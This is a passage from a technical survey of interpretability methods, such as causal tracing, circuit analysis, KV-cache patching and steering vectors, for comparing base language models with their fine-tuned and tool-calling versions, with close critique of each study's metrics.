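Traces from different studies are harder to compare. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 models whether they could answer a question, corrupted the subject, and restored one layer at a time. The yes-or-no judgment recovered most at about two-thirds of the model's depth. Meng and colleagues had found the peak for recalling facts at about one-third, and Fu, Wu and colleagues suggest from this contrast that the judgment is separate from recall.

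But the two traces differ in model, prompt and metric as well as in task. Tracing factual recall in the same Qwen models would be a fairer comparison and might well give a smaller gap.

Fu and colleagues measure the effect of fine-tuning itself with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a question it can answer than to one it can't. A change in confidence can't easily distort AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every logit by the same factor has no effect. After training on new facts, AUROC fell in six of seven models, and in Qwen2.5-3B it fell from 0.74 to 0.52. This is good evidence that the models' judgment of which questions they can answer didn't keep up with their new knowledge, but it doesn't show where in the model the mismatch arises.

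### Circuits that seem to grow

A circuit is a set of components that can do most of a task without the rest of the model. Prakash and colleagues looked for the attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box, then tested whether its fine-tuned versions use the same heads. They ran the original prompt, but replaced the signal along one path, such as from one head to another, with the signal from a prompt with random objects, labels and question. They scored each path by the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

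$$\frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}$$

This score depends on how confident the model was to begin with. If the right answer and one other token have all the probability, and the patch lowers their logit difference by $\delta$, the score is

$$-\frac{(1-p_{\text{org}})(1-e^{-\delta})}{1-p_{\text{org}}+p_{\text{org}}\,e^{-\delta}}$$

With $\delta = 1$, the relative change in probability is about −15% when the original probability is 0.9 and −46% when it is 0.5. A head with the same effect on the logits in both models would therefore look about three times as important in the less confident one.

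Prakash and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by ranking heads within each model, but the metric can still change the ranking. They average the score over 300 prompts, and prompts on which the model's prediction is uncertain affect the average more. A head that lowers the logit difference by 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 scores −24%, so it ranks above a head that lowers it by 1 at a probability of 0.9. Ranking by logit difference would reverse the order.

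Their circuit for Llama-7B has 72 heads. They tested it in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B by mean-ablating every head outside the circuit and measuring accuracy. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations, Goat-7B on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on arithmetic with full fine-tuning.

| Model | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit (72 heads) | Share of accuracy kept | Goat-7B's circuit (175 heads) |
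|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the base model's circuit clearly matters in all four models. A change in confidence doesn't affect accuracy, so it can't explain this result. But the share of accuracy kept is a ratio of two averages, and the circuit and the full model may answer different prompts correctly. In Vicuna-7B, accuracies of 0.65 and 0.67 would be possible even if the circuit and the full model were both right on the same prompt only 32% of the time.

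#### Where the 175 heads come from

Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch and found 175 heads in each. They conclude that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit. That may be true, but the difference in size from the base model's circuit is weak evidence for it.

Path patching ranks the heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in each arithmetic model, then removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, which left 72 and 175 respectively. They don't explain why the starting numbers differ. Because they started with only 90 heads in Llama-7B, they couldn't have found a circuit of 175 there, even if the model uses that many.

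The last column of the table suggests that Llama-7B has a larger circuit than the one found. The model does better with Goat-7B's 175 heads than with its own 72, so some of the additional heads help the base model too. If Prakash and colleagues had started with 200 heads in every model, they might have found circuits of similar size.

They also describe the larger circuits as approximately containing the original one. By their counts, each larger circuit contains 54 of the original's 72 members, and only 27 of the 40 heads that fetch the object's name. This overlap is far greater than chance, which would give about 3 of the 40, but a quarter of the original circuit is missing.

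A different experiment gives better evidence that fine-tuning added something. Prakash and colleagues removed the name-fetching heads from each full model. Accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.19 in Llama-7B, from 0.82 to 0.41 in Goat-7B and from 0.82 to 0.51 in FLoat-7B. The two arithmetic models kept more of their accuracy even though they each lost 68 heads, compared with 40 for Llama-7B. They therefore seem to have more heads that can fetch names, or backup heads that take over more effectively.

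### Connections that change more than components

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue instead that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections between components. They argue that earlier studies missed this because the base models in those studies could already do the task. They chose mathematical tasks on which Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, does badly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised its accuracy from 18% to 80% on addition and subtraction up to 300, and from 16% to 93% on number sequences.

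They treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP modules, and an edge carries the output of one node to another. To corrupt a prompt, they change the operator in a sum, one term of a sequence or the constant in a function. Patching every edge would take too long, so they estimate each edge's importance from gradients:

$$\left|\,(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L\,\right|$$

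Each edge's score is the difference between its corrupted and clean signals, multiplied by the average sensitivity of the loss $L$ to that signal at $m = 5$ points between the two. The highest-scoring 5% of edges form the circuit.

They repeated this at successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and calculated how fast the circuit changes:

$$R = \frac{100\%}{n\,N} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of nodes or edges that enter or leave the circuit in the $i$-th of the $n$ intervals between checkpoints, and $N$ is the number in the initial circuit. The rate for edges was 2 to 3 times the rate for nodes on addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.

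#### What the change rate measures

We should expect edges to change more than nodes, because a node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. Suppose each node has two edges in the circuit, and each edge independently has a 20% chance of dropping out between checkpoints. A node then has only a 4% chance of dropping out, so edges change five times as much as nodes. A factor of 2 to 3 is therefore not much evidence that fine-tuning works mainly by rewiring.

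The 5% cut-off also creates changes. Every circuit has the same number of edges, so when one enters, another has to leave. An edge close to the cut-off may leave at one checkpoint and return at the next, which counts as two changes even though the circuit ends up as it began. Selecting edges by a fixed score threshold, or comparing only the first and last checkpoints, could give quite different rates of change.

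Some of the change is probably real, because the number of changes fell steadily as training went on, which wouldn't happen if they came only from random error in the estimates. Wang and colleagues also measured how much a circuit changes when they alter between 10% and 90% of the prompts. Comparing this with the change between checkpoints would show how much of the latter is due to training, but they don't make that comparison. It matters because Méloux and colleagues found that similar methods can select quite different connections in the same model when the prompts change.

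The results provide some indirect support for using edges. Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most. This model scored 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. On sequences, the scores were 92.2% and 81.7%. Edge changes seem to identify useful layers, assuming the two versions used equally suitable learning rates, which Wang and colleagues don't report. They didn't test whether node changes would identify the same layers.

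#### A faithful circuit for wrong answers

Wang and colleagues report that their circuits reproduce more than 70% of the full model's performance, even before fine-tuning, when the model gets most of the answers wrong. This is possible because they use KL divergence, which doesn't depend on which answer is correct. They don't specify what they measure the divergence from. It can't be the full model's output, because the full model's divergence would then be zero, and their formula divides by it.

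The choice of metric changes what the comparison measures. Tracing with KL divergence compares the circuit behind the base model's mostly wrong answers with the circuit behind the fine-tuned model's mostly right ones, so it isn't surprising that the connections differ. Using the logit difference between the right answer and a contrast token would instead show where each model computes the right answer. In the base model, though, the total effect on this difference would often be close to zero, leaving little to trace.

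The disagreement with Prakash and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because both studies find that most components stay in place. Prakash and colleagues compared the heads in each circuit but not every connection between them, and their base model could already do much of the task.

### Using the other model as the baseline

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) uses another form of cross-model patching, which also needs no corrupted prompt. One model processes the prompt, and the other generates the answer using the first model's KV cache. This cache contains two vectors per token from each attention layer, a key and a value, which are used to find and retrieve information when processing later tokens. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's cache tests whether fine-tuned behaviour comes from how the model processes the prompt or from how it generates the answer.

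Loos and Eberle used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 tasks each. Some tasks taught a convention, such as always answering in German or in lower case. Others taught a disposition, such as giving bad medical advice, or a capability, such as extracting records in JSON. They swapped the cache for all prompt tokens except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer. They sampled 20 answers to each of 43 to 150 prompts and counted how often the behaviour appeared.

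The base model usually picked up conventions and dispositions when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it had to use the base model's cache. For example, Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model did so 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned cache and never without it. Capabilities mostly didn't transfer to the base model, and the fine-tuned model mostly kept them when it used the base model's cache. Loos and Eberle conclude that conventions and dispositions are largely in the cache, while capabilities depend more on the weights used to write the answer.

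#### Two measures of transfer

Counting behaviours creates a threshold below which a patch's effect is invisible. Loos and Eberle sampled with a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. Suppose the first word of an answer is either English or German. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, it never samples the German word unless the model gives that word a probability of at least about 18%. A patch that raises this probability from 1% to 17% would appear to do nothing.

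Loos and Eberle observe that behaviours tend to appear almost fully or hardly at all. Their sampling settings turn small probabilities into 0 and large ones into 1, which may exaggerate this pattern.

They also used a continuous measure based on KL divergence, which places the patched model's predictions on a scale from 0 (base) to 1 (fine-tuned). When they extended the swapped cache one token at a time, the predictions shifted mostly at a few positions, especially in the system prompt and the chat template. The capabilities stayed closer to the base model by this measure too, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the difference between capabilities and conventions.

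The continuous measure scores predictions on an answer that the model supplying the cache has already written. Once that answer begins in German, the base model will also predict more German, so later tokens provide little evidence about which model would have started in German on its own. Loos and Eberle warn that the measure doesn't necessarily correspond to behaviour.

Template tokens also matter for parallel tracing. Du and colleagues traced facts on plain text, which is reasonable for facts. Using plain text to trace conventions and dispositions would leave out the template positions that seem to carry them, and could wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had changed very little.

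Whether researchers attribute a gain to the cache or to the weights also depends on where their experiment splits the computation between the two models. In the box-tracking task, the heads that explain the gain after fine-tuning act at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. When Loos and Eberle swap the prompt's cache, the receiving model still chooses the first answer token from its own logits. They would therefore probably attribute this gain to the weights, although Prakash and colleagues transferred it by copying activations.

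Two results limit these conclusions. When the fine-tuned models used the base model's cache throughout the semantic parsing task, 17% to 41% of their answers collapsed into repetition, so part of the lost capability is a general breakdown. With a higher learning rate or full fine-tuning, the fine-tuned models relied less on their own cache for conventions. Where a behaviour is located therefore depends on the training method as well as the measurement method.

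### When the interventions fail

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The developers trained the model first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Dalton used addition problems because the carries, the digits passed from one column to the next, are always known.

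A simple classifier could read the carries from the activations about equally well in the first and last checkpoints, but changing the activations didn't reliably change the answer. Dalton used pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that swapping the carry should change only that column's digit. Distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to swap, produced the predicted answer on 1.6% of 64 pairs in the first checkpoint and 12.5% in the last. Ordinary activation patching at layer 27 and the eight tokens before the column's calculation never produced the predicted answer on another 64 pairs.

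These percentages depend on a strict criterion, which counts a swap as successful only if the complete answer matches the prediction. Suppose a swap changes the right digit half the time and leaves each of four other digits intact 80% of the time. If these events are independent, the swap succeeds on about 20% of pairs. A logit difference between the old and new digits would show a partial effect on the carry, even if another digit were wrong.

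The increase from 1.6% to 12.5% is an increase from one success to eight. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is modest evidence of a difference given how many interventions Dalton tried. A real difference might mean that the last checkpoint makes more use of an internal carry, but the search learns a separate swap for each model and may have worked better in the last one. Dalton doesn't claim that the carry became more important.

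The failure of activation patching in all 64 attempts is also ambiguous. The true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. The model was also writing out its reasoning, so it might have reread a carry from the text. A patch at layer 27 can affect only later layers, and earlier layers may already have used the original carry. Dalton suggests that the representations may be distributed or nonlinear, but adds that the experiments can't distinguish these explanations from a poor choice of location, poor optimisation or a mistaken idea of what a carry is inside the model. If an intervention fails in two models for reasons like these, the shared failure isn't evidence that the models work in the same way.

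Dalton found clearer differences by transferring text. Each checkpoint answered problems after reading reasoning written by another checkpoint. Reasoning from the last checkpoint led to higher accuracy in all three, and the checkpoints scored about the same when they read the same reasoning. Transferring text avoids one problem with copying activations, since all three checkpoints can read the same text even if their internal representations differ.

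Dalton also blocked the model's attention to one step of its reasoning at a time and measured the KL divergence in its later predictions. Steps that use a carry had larger effects in the second and third checkpoints than in the first. Greater confidence could explain some of this increase, because multiplying the logits usually enlarges the divergence. Steps that only format the answer had small effects in every checkpoint, but this doesn't rule out a confidence effect, since a small divergence would stay fairly small even if the logits were multiplied. Dalton also compared carry steps with random steps in the same checkpoint, which is a safer comparison.

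The table lists the main comparisons. Its last column is inference throughout.

| Study | Corruption or baseline | Metric | Reported conclusion | What another choice could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Swapped subject; activations from the other model | Log probability ratio, cut into bins | Knowledge stays in the same locations; post-training adds new representations | Keeping weak effects could reveal smaller sites that changed |
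| Fu and colleagues | Corrupted subject; published peak for factual recall | Probability of "yes" relative to "no"; AUROC | The judgment peaks later than recall and doesn't keep up with new facts | Tracing recall in the same models could narrow the gap in depth |
| Prakash and colleagues | Prompt with random objects, labels and question; mean ablation | Relative probability; accuracy | The same circuit remains, with added heads | Equal starting sizes could shrink the difference between 72 and 175 heads |
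| Wang and colleagues | Changed operator, number or term | Gradient scores; KL divergence | Edges change 2 to 3 times as much as nodes | A baseline for chance and for shared edges could remove much of the contrast |
| Loos and Eberle | KV cache from the other model | Rate of behaviour; KL divergence | Conventions and dispositions are mostly in the cache, capabilities mostly in the weights | Measuring probabilities before sampling could reveal more partial transfer |
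| Dalton | Problem with the opposite carry | Complete predicted answer | Carries are readable, but the interventions don't reliably control them | Scoring single digits could reveal partial control |

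## What changes when the model was fine-tuned to call tools?

Fine-tuning a model to call tools can teach it to give an answer that its base model cannot give. Both models have tokens for "Paris" and "TRUE", but a tool call often begins with a special token that has no other use. A trace that scores only this token may show no effect in the base model, whatever that model computes.

An application offers tools to a model by listing them in the prompt, with the arguments each one takes and the format of a call. The model calls a tool by writing its name and arguments in that format, and the application runs it. In Qwen3, a family of open models, a call starts with a special token. With written reasoning switched off, the output starts with this token if the model calls a tool and with ordinary text if it doesn't, so the first output position is enough to tell which it does.

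### One verb flips the decision

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, traced the decision to call a tool, mainly in Qwen3-8B. In a typical pair of prompts, the model has a tool for writing files. It calls the tool when asked to "write" a function and replies in text when asked to "discuss" one. They collected 500 such pairs for each of seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, and scored the token that opens a tool call in each family. For each model, they kept only pairs in which changing the verb changed its decision, so the seven sets of prompts differ.

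In causal tracing terms, this is token replacement with the verb as the key token. Gong and colleagues restored one vector at a time and counted how often the call token became the most likely first token. In early layers, the effect was at the verb. By layer 24 of 36, it had moved to the last position of the prompt, where restoring the vector brought back the call on all 200 held-out prompts.

They then averaged the difference between the two runs at this place over the other 300 pairs to get a "tool-call vector". Adding it made the model call the tool on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped every call on "write" prompts. In a separate test with vectors fitted at each layer, adding the vector at layer 23 also started a call every time, but subtracting it left 12% of calls in place. The decision therefore seems to form one layer earlier when tested by restoring it than when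 tested by breaking it.

### A tendency that probability can hide

Qwen3-8B tends to call the tool even without a verb like "write". With neutral verbs such as "handle" or "process", the average probability of the call token was 0.85, compared with 0.004 for analysis verbs such as "discuss". To find the source of this tendency, Gong and colleagues removed parts of the prompt. The table gives their average probabilities and the log-odds differences calculated from them. Log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), compare the call token's probability with that of all other tokens combined and have no upper or lower limit.

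| Parts of the prompt kept | Neutral verb | Analysis verb | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool list, format template | 0.8486 | 0.0038 | 0.845 | 7.3 |
| Role instructions, format template | 0.9521 | 0.4108 | 0.541 | 3.4 |
| Format template | 1.0000 | 0.9952 | 0.005 | at least 4.5 |
| Role instructions, tool list | 0.0000006 | 0.0000000008 | 0.0000006 | 6.6 |

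The format template accounts for most of the model's tendency to call tools, since without it the probability of a call falls below one in a million. Gong and colleagues add that the tool list makes the model sensitive to the wording of the request. The log-odds support this when the role instructions are in place, as the tool list raises the difference in log-odds from 3.4 to 7.3. But the model also responds to the verb when it sees only the template, although the probabilities are too close to 1 to show the effect.

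In the last row, which matters most for a base model, the verb has almost no effect on the probability of a call but changes the log-odds nearly as much as in the full prompt. A model that almost never calls a tool could therefore still respond to the verb, and a probability map would miss it. The log-odds are only approximate because they come from averages. They can also mislead, because if "discuss" raises the probability of some ordinary first word, every unlikely token loses probability, including the call token. Scoring an unrelated special token in the same way would reveal this.

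The choice of metric also affects Gong and colleagues' main explanation, that analysis verbs suppress the tendency to call tools while execution verbs such as "write" largely leave it unchanged. In a test on 300 tasks, the average probability of a call was 0.9993 with execution verbs, 0.8547 with neutral verbs and 0.0080 with analysis verbs. Relative to neutral verbs, execution verbs raise the probability by 0.14 and analysis verbs lower it by 0.85, but in log-odds the two effects are much closer in size, at about 5.5 and 6.6.

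Their better evidence for suppression comes from inside the model. They split the outputs of the MLP modules in layers 20 to 23 into simpler features and found that the features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the vector as those more active on execution prompts. Silencing five of the suppressing features raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%. So suppression is probably real, but execution verbs may have a larger effect than the probabilities suggest.

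Because of this tendency, noise and replacement could also give very different traces. Replacing "write" with "discuss" lowers the call probability from 0.99 to 0.01. Noise on the verb might instead leave the model with a task and no clear instruction. The average call probability was 0.33 with no verb and 0.85 with a neutral verb, so noise might lower the probability by only between 0.14 and 0.67. A base model without the tendency would stay near zero under either corruption. The figures for noise are a guess from the results for other prompts, but they suggest that the corrupted runs of the two models would start from very different call probabilities.

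### Two metrics on one intervention

Gong and colleagues also tested the vector from the coding prompts on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools available. They subtracted the vector where Qwen3-8B was about to call a tool and added it where the model was about to reply in text. They repeated the subtraction on requests with no explicit instruction, such as questions that begin "Is it true that". For each test, they report the average change in the call token's logit and the share of decisions that changed.

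| Prompts | Intervention | Change in call logit | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding pairs | Add vector | +7.39 | 100% |
| Coding pairs | Subtract vector | −7.48 | 100% |
| Multi-turn conversations | Add vector | +19.42 | 70.0% |
| Multi-turn conversations | Subtract vector | −5.55 | 36.7% |
| Requests without an instruction | Subtract vector | −9.95 | 93.1% |

In the multi-turn conversations, subtracting the vector lowers the call logit by 5.55 but stops only 36.7% of calls. The effect looks strong on the first metric and moderate on the second because a call stops only when another token's logit overtakes the call token's. If the other logits don't change, a drop of 5.55 stops the call when the call token leads by 3 but not when it leads by 10.

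Adding the vector raises the call logit by more than twice as much in conversations as on coding prompts, yet it changes fewer decisions there. In conversations, the call logit may have started further below the highest logit, or the vector may have raised the logits of competing tokens too. Measuring the gap between the call logit and the highest competing logit before and after the intervention could separate these explanations, which the call logit alone can't do.

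The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Subtracting each model's own vector stopped 36.7% of calls in Qwen3-8B and 97.0% in Qwen3-14B. The vector may matter more in the larger model, or the larger model's calls may have had narrower leads. In Qwen3.5-4B, subtracting the vector stopped 88.4% of calls, but adding it started a call on only 7.5% of text turns. The vector would seem to have much more control over calling if a study reported only the first of these two rates than if it reported only the second.

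### When the base model has no usable call token

All seven models in this study had been post-trained, although Gong and colleagues call them "base models" in their list of licences. Any claim about a model with only pretraining is therefore an inference.

The base model's vocabulary may not contain the call token, in which case there is no logit to measure. The base model's tokenizer would also split the marker into ordinary pieces wherever it appears in the format template, so positions in the two models' prompts would no longer match. If the vocabulary does contain the token, the base model may have had little or no training on it. The token's logit would then depend on output weights that training never adapted to this use, so a change in the logit would reveal little about tools. The token's embedding could also be untrained, which matters because the template puts the token in the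 prompt.

Even with a trained call token, the base model may reply in text to both "write" and "discuss". The total effect would then be close to zero in probability and perhaps small in logits too, making normalised effects unreliable. Selecting pairs that flip the tuned model's decision doesn't help, because it guarantees a large total effect only in that model.

The verb swap may also affect the base model differently. In Qwen3-8B, the word "review" led to a call on 4% of requests when the available tool wrote files, and on 100% when the tool submitted reviews. So the swap's effect depends on how the model relates the request to the tool, and the model may have learned this during fine-tuning.

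A base model could therefore give a flat map even if it already separates requests to act from requests to discuss, because it may lack the final step that turns this distinction into a call. Gong and colleagues found such a step in Qwen3-8B, where attention heads and MLP modules after layer 24 convert the state at that layer into support for the call token. Fine-tuning could have added only this step.

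Cross-model patching could test this idea. The researcher would copy the base model's layer-24 vector from a "write" prompt into the tuned model's run on the matching "discuss" prompt, then check whether the tuned model makes a call. This avoids the problem of the missing token, because the tuned model produces the output. Training a classifier on the base model's activations would give weaker evidence. In all seven tuned models, a classifier could tell the two kinds of verb apart by layer 0 or 1, long before the decision, so a classifier that succeeds on the base model may show only that the verb is in the prompt.

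### Readouts that both models can use

A researcher can instead trace which tool the model chooses, with two tool names as r and r'. *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that suit this well. Each prompt gives the tool list and the request, then begins the answer in JSON and stops at the quotation mark before the tool's name. The next token should then begin a tool name, in both base and tuned models. The researcher can use a replacement corruption, replacing a translation request with a calculation request, and measure the effect by the logit difference between the first tokens of "translate" and "calculate".

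Some base models can choose the right tool for a request. From a list of 15 tools, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B named the right one for 14 of 15 requests, and its base model did so for 10. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B got all 15 right, and its base model got 13. On BFCL, a harder benchmark of tool calls, supplying the start of the JSON answer raised the Qwen 3 4B base model's accuracy from 58% to 80%, but the Gemma 3 4B base model stayed below 3% with or without that start. Researchers should therefore check that a base model can do the task before tracing it.

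Because the prompt has already opened the call, this readout can't show whether the model would have started one itself. It also requires the two tool names to have different first tokens, and four of the 15 tools begin with "get". When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B towards a chosen tool, they succeeded on 83% of pairs when judged by the first token but only 56% when judged by the full name.

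#### Scoring whole calls

The log-probability of a whole call $y$ is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Subtracting the same sum for an alternative gives a score that doesn't depend on the first token alone. The alternative can be another call or a text reply. If the base model lacks the call token, the researcher can write the call in ordinary characters.

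Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that the later tokens are informative. They used the margin between the two most likely tools to predict which calls on BFCL were wrong. In Gemma 3 4B, the margin between first tokens gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance, while the margin between full names gave 0.83. In Llama 3.1 8B the values were 0.56 and 0.76, but in Qwen 3 4B using the full names didn't help.

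Length distorts the difference in log-probability between a tool call and a short reply. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 30-token call has a log-probability of −3.2 and a five-token reply has −0.5. If a more confident model gives every token 0.99, the values are −0.30 and −0.05, so the gap shrinks from 2.6 to 0.25 without any change in preference per token. Scoring only the tool names reduces this problem and leaves out the arguments, which mostly follow once the model has written the name.

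A whole-call score can also make late layers look less important than a first-token score does in the same model. Patching the last layer at the last prompt position affects only the first output token, because later positions can't attend to that layer's output, whereas patching an earlier layer can affect every token in the call.

#### Examples in a shared format

A few examples in the prompt could teach both models to write "call" or "answer" before doing anything else. These two words then serve as r and r', and the trace covers the decision whether to use a tool. Du and colleagues used the same method for true and false statements. However, the tuned model's tendency to call tools depends heavily on its own format template. In plain text, the model might solve the task from the examples without using what fine-tuning added, so the researcher should also trace it with its usual template.

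A shared format is still worth using. Wu and colleagues averaged the activations for each tool in Gemma 3 4B and its base model, then used each model's averages to identify tools from the other's activations. In the middle layers, this was 78% to 93% as accurate as using each model's own averages. The transfer was much weaker when each model used its own template, so a difference in format can look like a difference in how the models represent tools. However, a text encoder given only the request did about as well as the activations, so the shared information may be about the request's topic rather than the choice of tool.

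The choice between two tool names is probably the best starting point for comparing a base model with its tuned version, because it can be measured with a true logit difference and some base models already give sensible answers. Studying the decision whether to call a tool requires the shared format and more caution in interpreting what the tuned model is doing.

### More than two possible actions

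A model with tools can call one, answer directly, ask for missing information, or decline the request. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, scored these four actions by feeding the model a text for each and measuring how likely that text was under the model. They then tried to correct wrong decisions by adding vectors to the model's activations.

In one test on Qwen3-8B, the model called a tool on 87 requests it should have declined. Steering moved 52 of these away from a call, and 38 of the 52 ended at the right action, a target-hit rate of 0.73. A baseline that adjusted the output scores produced almost the same net gain in correct decisions, but its target-hit rate was 0.64. This rate fits 37 out of 58, which would mean 21 decisions moved from one wrong action to another, compared with 14 under steering. These moves between wrong actions would all count as successes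 if the score recorded only "call" or "no call".

The comparison illustrates the problem but is weak evidence that steering is better. If we treat the two sets of decisions as independent, the difference between 0.73 and 0.64 is only about one standard error. More strikingly, steering on Phi-3.5-mini broke 52 of the 93 initially correct decisions on which it intervened. It also corrected 107 wrong decisions, for a net gain of 55.

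A trace that measures only the difference between the scores for calling a tool and replying in text can give two patches the same effect even when they lead the model to different actions. Suppose that in the corrupted run, a tuned model scores a text reply at 4, asking for more information at 2, and both calling and declining at 0. One patch raises the call to 4 and lowers the text reply to 0. Another leaves the call at 0 and lowers the text reply to −4. Both change the difference from −4 to 4, but the model calls a tool after the first patch and asks for more information after the second. If fine-tuning taught the model to ask for more information, the base model may react differently to the second patch, even if the difference between calling and replying is the same in both models. Reporting the scores of all four actions would show this.

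### The available base checkpoints

Wu and colleagues come closest to tracing a base model and its tuned version on tool use. Their main comparisons include the base versions of five Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, they took the request "What is the weather in Tokyo?" and replaced the vector at its last position with the one from "Hello, how are you today?". This changed the logit of the token that had been most likely by 10.7 in the tuned Gemma 3 4B and 3.4 in its base model, and by 7.4 in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 in its base model.

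In both pairs, these ratios of three to five come from the last layer, where replacing the vector replaces the entire output. The figures therefore measure the total effect of swapping the prompts, in the raw logit of one token, and don't show that fine-tuning strengthened a particular layer. Some of the gap could arise because the tuned model is more confident, or because it received a chat template while the base model received a plain prompt. Wu and colleagues don't treat the layer with the largest change as the place where the model chooses a tool.

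Both they and Gong and colleagues use pairs of real prompts for their patching experiments, while Li and Li steer the model without a corrupted prompt. None of the three studies appears to compare noise with replacement, and probability with logit difference, on a base model and its tool-tuned version. The studies therefore don't show how much findings about what tool training changed would vary across the four combinations.

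## How can a researcher tell a real difference from an effect of the measurement?

A researcher can rule out the common measurement effects one at a time, starting with the checks that take the least work, but no single experiment can settle whether a difference is real. Researchers have used most parts of the procedure below separately, but no published comparison of a base model and its fine-tuned version appears to have used the whole procedure.

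### Before drawing a map

The researcher should first run each model without patching and report the logits of $r$ and $r'$, the probability of $r$, and the total effect. This takes only two runs per prompt and model, and it often explains a difference between the maps in advance. If the total effect is close to zero in one model, a parallel trace of that model isn't worth running.

Both models should then receive the same noise draws and prompts, limited to pairs that both answer correctly. This makes the comparison fair but may favour prompts that the two models process alike. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct version on multiple-choice questions, converting the vector at each layer into answer probabilities as if it were the last layer. When the two models chose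 the same answer, these probabilities stayed close throughout, and the main difference was that the instruct model was more confident. When they chose different answers, the probabilities diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. Some divergence is inevitable if the final answers differ, but the result is still a reason to report how many prompts the filter removed and what they were about.

### The same experiment four ways

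The researcher next traces both models with noise and with replacement, and scores every patch by probability and by normalised logit difference. Both metrics come from the same runs, so two sets of runs per model, one for each corruption, give four maps.

| Where the models differ | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Only in probability, under both corruptions | Confidence changed, or a new token took some of the probability | Rescale the base model's logits |
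| Only under noise, in both metrics | One model tolerates noise better | Compare the corrupted runs and try several noise levels |
| Only under replacement, in both metrics | The replaced prompt affects the models differently, or noise hides a real change | Check both models' answers and try other replacements |
| Only in logit difference, under both corruptions | Probability is too close to 0 or 1 to show the change | Look at the logits of $r$ and $r'$ separately |
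| In all four combinations | The computation may have changed | Test new prompts, control fine-tunes and cross-model patching |

A difference can seem to appear under only one corruption because the other measurement is less precise. Suppose the models differ by 0.10 ± 0.04 under noise and by 0.07 ± 0.08 under replacement. Only the noise interval excludes zero, but the two estimates are close. The researcher has to show that the gap between 0.10 and 0.07 is larger than random error would explain before claiming that the difference depends on the corruption.

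Agreement across all four combinations is good evidence of a real difference, but not proof. The two metrics score the same runs, so the four combinations come from only two experiments. All four maps also share the prompts, the chat template, the contrast token and the number of layers patched at once, and a problem with any of these could affect every map. Normalised logit difference can also be misleading if fine-tuning raises confidence only on clean prompts or strengthens only some components.

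All four maps are also made by restoring clean activations. At sites where the models differ, it is worth putting corrupted activations into the clean run too. In that test, a component that fine-tuning left unchanged can look less important because a new backup component compensates for it. The apparent drop in importance could be large, since Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups make up for about 70% of what a disabled component contributed.

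### A rescaled copy of the base model

Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same factor changes its probability map without changing anything inside the model. As a control, a researcher can therefore rescale the base model's logits until it is as confident as the fine-tuned model, then recompute its map. Any difference between the two models' original maps that this rescaling reproduces can be explained without an internal change.

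This control is a proposal based on the algebra, and no published trace appears to use it. A researcher who has saved the logits from every patched run can apply the factor afterwards, without new model runs.

Here is an invented example, with patching effects in probability:

| | Base | Base with logits doubled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Layer below | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
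| Layer above | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

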